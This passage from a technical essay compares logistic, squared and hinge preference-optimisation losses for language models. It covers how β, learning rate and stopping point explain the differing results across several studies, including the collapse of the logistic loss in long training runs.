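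These curves show what each loss can achieve with a suitable β, learning rate and stopping point, but not how easy those settings are to find. The estimate of peak performance for each β was the 90th percentile over training, so a loss that did well briefly and then deteriorated could still score highly.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the original human labels and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. The judge compared 2,000 summaries from each model with those of the starting model. The six losses again peaked at similar levels, this time with β between 0.1 and 1. At β = 0.1, the models were roughly level when the judge compared them with one another. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right β matters more than choosing the loss.

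### The logistic loss collapsed in a long run

Agarwal and colleagues reached a different result on the same task, using a model the same size as RSO's. They paired each loss, logistic and squared, with each of two scores, the log-ratio to the reference policy and the plain log-probability. They trained each of the four combinations for 20,000 steps and regularly asked a Gemini model to compare the summaries from each run with those of the starting model.

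Both versions of the logistic loss and both versions of the squared loss improved at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared versions peaked after a similar number of steps and mostly kept their performance. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the logistic versions collapsed because both texts' log-probabilities fell further than under the squared loss, but they didn't test this by preventing the fall.

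The final gaps fit their explanation. The table includes the earlier figures for DPO and IPO, as well as the runs without a reference policy, for which it gives the plain gap. The curvatures are again with respect to the scaled gap.

| Loss and score | β | Final gap | Final scaled gap | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with reference | 0.1 | 73.2 | 7.3 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic, without reference | 0.1 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 0.00068 |
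| Squared, with reference | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Squared, without reference | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2 |

The runs use different values of β, which exaggerates the contrast between the logistic loss's gap of 73 and the squared loss's 4.7. The scaled gaps are directly comparable, and the logistic loss's final scaled gap was about three times the squared loss's, compared with about sixteen times for the unscaled gaps. The squared loss also didn't hold the gap at its target. At β = 0.5 the target is 2, and the average gap was more than twice that, perhaps because pairs share weights.

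Agarwal and colleagues tried only three values of β for each loss: 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Near the reference policy, the squared loss at 0.5 corresponds to the logistic loss at 1.0, but the logistic run in the table used 0.1, a tenth of the matching value. In Tang and colleagues' artificial setting, the best value for most losses was about 10, far above the range Agarwal and colleagues tried.

However, different values of β may not explain the whole result. The squared loss did about equally well at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, so it didn't depend on a large β. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, so raising β within the range didn't improve it overall. But "best" could refer to the height of the peak, and a larger β might have lowered the peak while slowing the collapse.

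The reference policy had a modest effect. With the squared loss, the version that used it was consistently better. With the logistic loss, the two versions looked alike when Gemini compared them with the starting model. When Gemini compared them with each other, the version without the reference was slightly ahead early on but far behind after about 5,000 steps, by which point both models had become poor.

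### Why a long run gives a different answer

The results are compatible because the studies stopped training at different points. If Agarwal and colleagues had stopped at 2,000 steps, they would have found little difference between the curves. The RSO team chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to their reward model, so a model that collapsed later would still have received a good score.

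| | Learning rate | β | Checkpoints evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* | 0.00001 | 0.05 for every loss | The best, chosen by a reward model |
| Tang and colleagues, artificial labels | 0.00001 or 0.00003 | A wide range | Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 | At regular intervals, up to 20,000 steps |

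Tang and colleagues also trained for 20,000 steps, but at much lower learning rates. Adding up the learning rate over all steps gives a rough comparison of the runs. The total is 0.2 for the lower of their two rates. Agarwal and colleagues raised their rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps and then kept it constant, so they reached 0.2 after about 3,000 steps and finished at 1.9. This calculation ignores differences in optimiser settings and gradients, but it suggests that most of the collapse happened after far more training than Tang and colleagues gave their models at their lower rate.

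The timing of the peak also calls for some caution. It came at step 2,000, just as the learning rate reached its full value, and a lower rate might have delayed the logistic collapse or made it milder. At 32 pairs per step, the model had seen 64,000 pairs by then, less than one pass through a dataset of 93,000. The whole run would be about seven passes. All four combinations had a KL penalty with weight 0.005, which was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

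The squared loss therefore has a practical advantage when nobody can check the model during training. With a validation set and a good judge, early stopping gives the logistic loss much of the same protection. The theory of curvature and tails predicts such a difference, but not how many steps it takes to appear.

### DPO and IPO on larger models

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each method started from a fine-tuned model. For most methods, they searched at least six values of β and several learning rates and reported the best result. DPO and IPO use the same log-ratio gap, so comparing them isolates the difference between the logistic and squared losses.

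Gorbatovski and colleagues write the IPO target as 1/(2β), so the table lists twice their β for IPO to match the common scale.

| Test and model | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

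ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers. The mathematics score is the average share of correct answers over six problem sets, so it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The largest difference between the losses was half a point, on mathematics at 14 billion parameters. This is small compared with the gain from preference training, before which the fine-tuned model scored 24.0 per cent.

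Across the study's six combinations of model and task, DPO's best β was between 1 and 5 times as large as IPO's, with a geometric mean of 2.8. The expansion near the reference policy predicts a factor of 2, which is reasonable agreement for a search over widely spaced values. Comparing the two methods at equal β would therefore usually have put one of them at a disadvantage.

The small values of β suggest why the two methods performed so similarly. At β = 0.002, IPO's target for ρ is 500. Training made one pass over the UltraFeedback dataset, about 480 steps. If most gaps were still far below 500 at the end, the squared loss had hardly begun to limit them, and the logistic loss at β = 0.003 would also have been close to a straight line. The two curves differ mainly at large scaled gaps, which such a short run may never reach. The tie is therefore good evidence about short, well-tuned training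 but weak evidence about training for many passes.

The larger differences in this study were between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise because their preference loss depends on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. The other four methods are pointwise, so they push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. On ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 per cent and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3. The same division appeared with Mistral, but it was inconsistent or absent with the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

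Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Answers to some prompts tend to score higher than answers to others. A pointwise loss trains the model to remove these differences, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by them. In a simulation with very small networks, pairwise losses gave higher accuracy only for networks of intermediate size. The smallest networks did about equally well with either type of loss, and the largest had enough capacity to both learn the ranking and remove the differences.

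The study also weakens the case for using a reference policy. SimPO and ORPO don't use one, yet they scored 21.5 and 20.9 per cent on ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, slightly above DPO and IPO. Both methods correct each sequence's score for length, unlike the plain hinge in the RSO experiments, and this correction may partly replace the reference policy used in DPO. The reference policy did seem to help when the starting model had seen only 1 to 5 per cent of the usual fine-tuning data, since DPO and IPO then did better than SimPO and ORPO.

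### The learning rate is part of the comparison

A search over β alone would not have been enough. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares DPO runs that have the same product of β and learning rate. On the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, one run used β = 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.0002, and the other used β = 0.1 with a rate of 0.0001. Their losses on held-out pairs agreed to the third decimal place, but after six passes the β = 0.05 model's KL divergence from the reference was about ten times the other's. In a similar test on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, the losses differed by at most 0.009 and the KL divergences by a factor of about 6.5.

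The loss on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Two loss functions could do equally well on held-out pairs even if one moved the model much further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues' graphs of quality against KL divergence are more informative than a single score.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes a much larger controlled comparison of 51 training algorithms, including DPO and 19 other methods that learn from fixed preference pairs. These 20 methods were compared using the same model, data order and optimiser, so that only the loss differed. The ranking of the algorithms depended on model size and sometimes reversed. Even in a well-controlled test, the algorithm that performs best on 3-billion-parameter models may therefore not be the best for larger ones.

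The hinge loss has received less attention on these newer models, and Gorbatovski and colleagues left it out. *BPO* (2025) reports scores of 41.7 for the hinge and 43.1 for the squared loss when both are applied to the ordinary gap, ρ. Replacing ρ with a different function of the two texts' rewards raised the hinge's score to 46.7 and the squared loss's to 43.9. The hinge gained 5.0 points, more than three times the original difference between the two losses, and now scored higher than the squared loss.

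### Noisy labels and BRIO's margin

None of these comparisons shows which loss works best when labels are wrong, although the slopes of the losses suggest that the choice should matter. The data in these experiments did contain errors, since the reward model that labelled the RSO samples agreed with people on only 73 per cent of held-out pairs for TL;DR and 70 per cent for HH. The logistic loss and the hinge on ρ still scored within 4 points of each other on those samples. Tang and colleagues likewise found similar peaks with human labels and with labels from a model.

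These results suggest that none of the losses is clearly better with ordinary amounts of disagreement, but the experiments changed other things along with the labels. A direct test would reverse a known share of the labels, keep the texts the same, and tune β again for each loss, because fitting the labels less closely might help any of the losses when more labels are wrong.

None of these studies compares BRIO's rank-scaled hinge with DPO on the same preference data. The hinges in the RSO experiments and in Tang and colleagues' work both have a constant margin, and SLiC's test of rank scaling included no logistic loss. The RSO experiments could have included this comparison, since they had eight texts per prompt and a reward model that could rank them, but they used the texts only as separate pairs.
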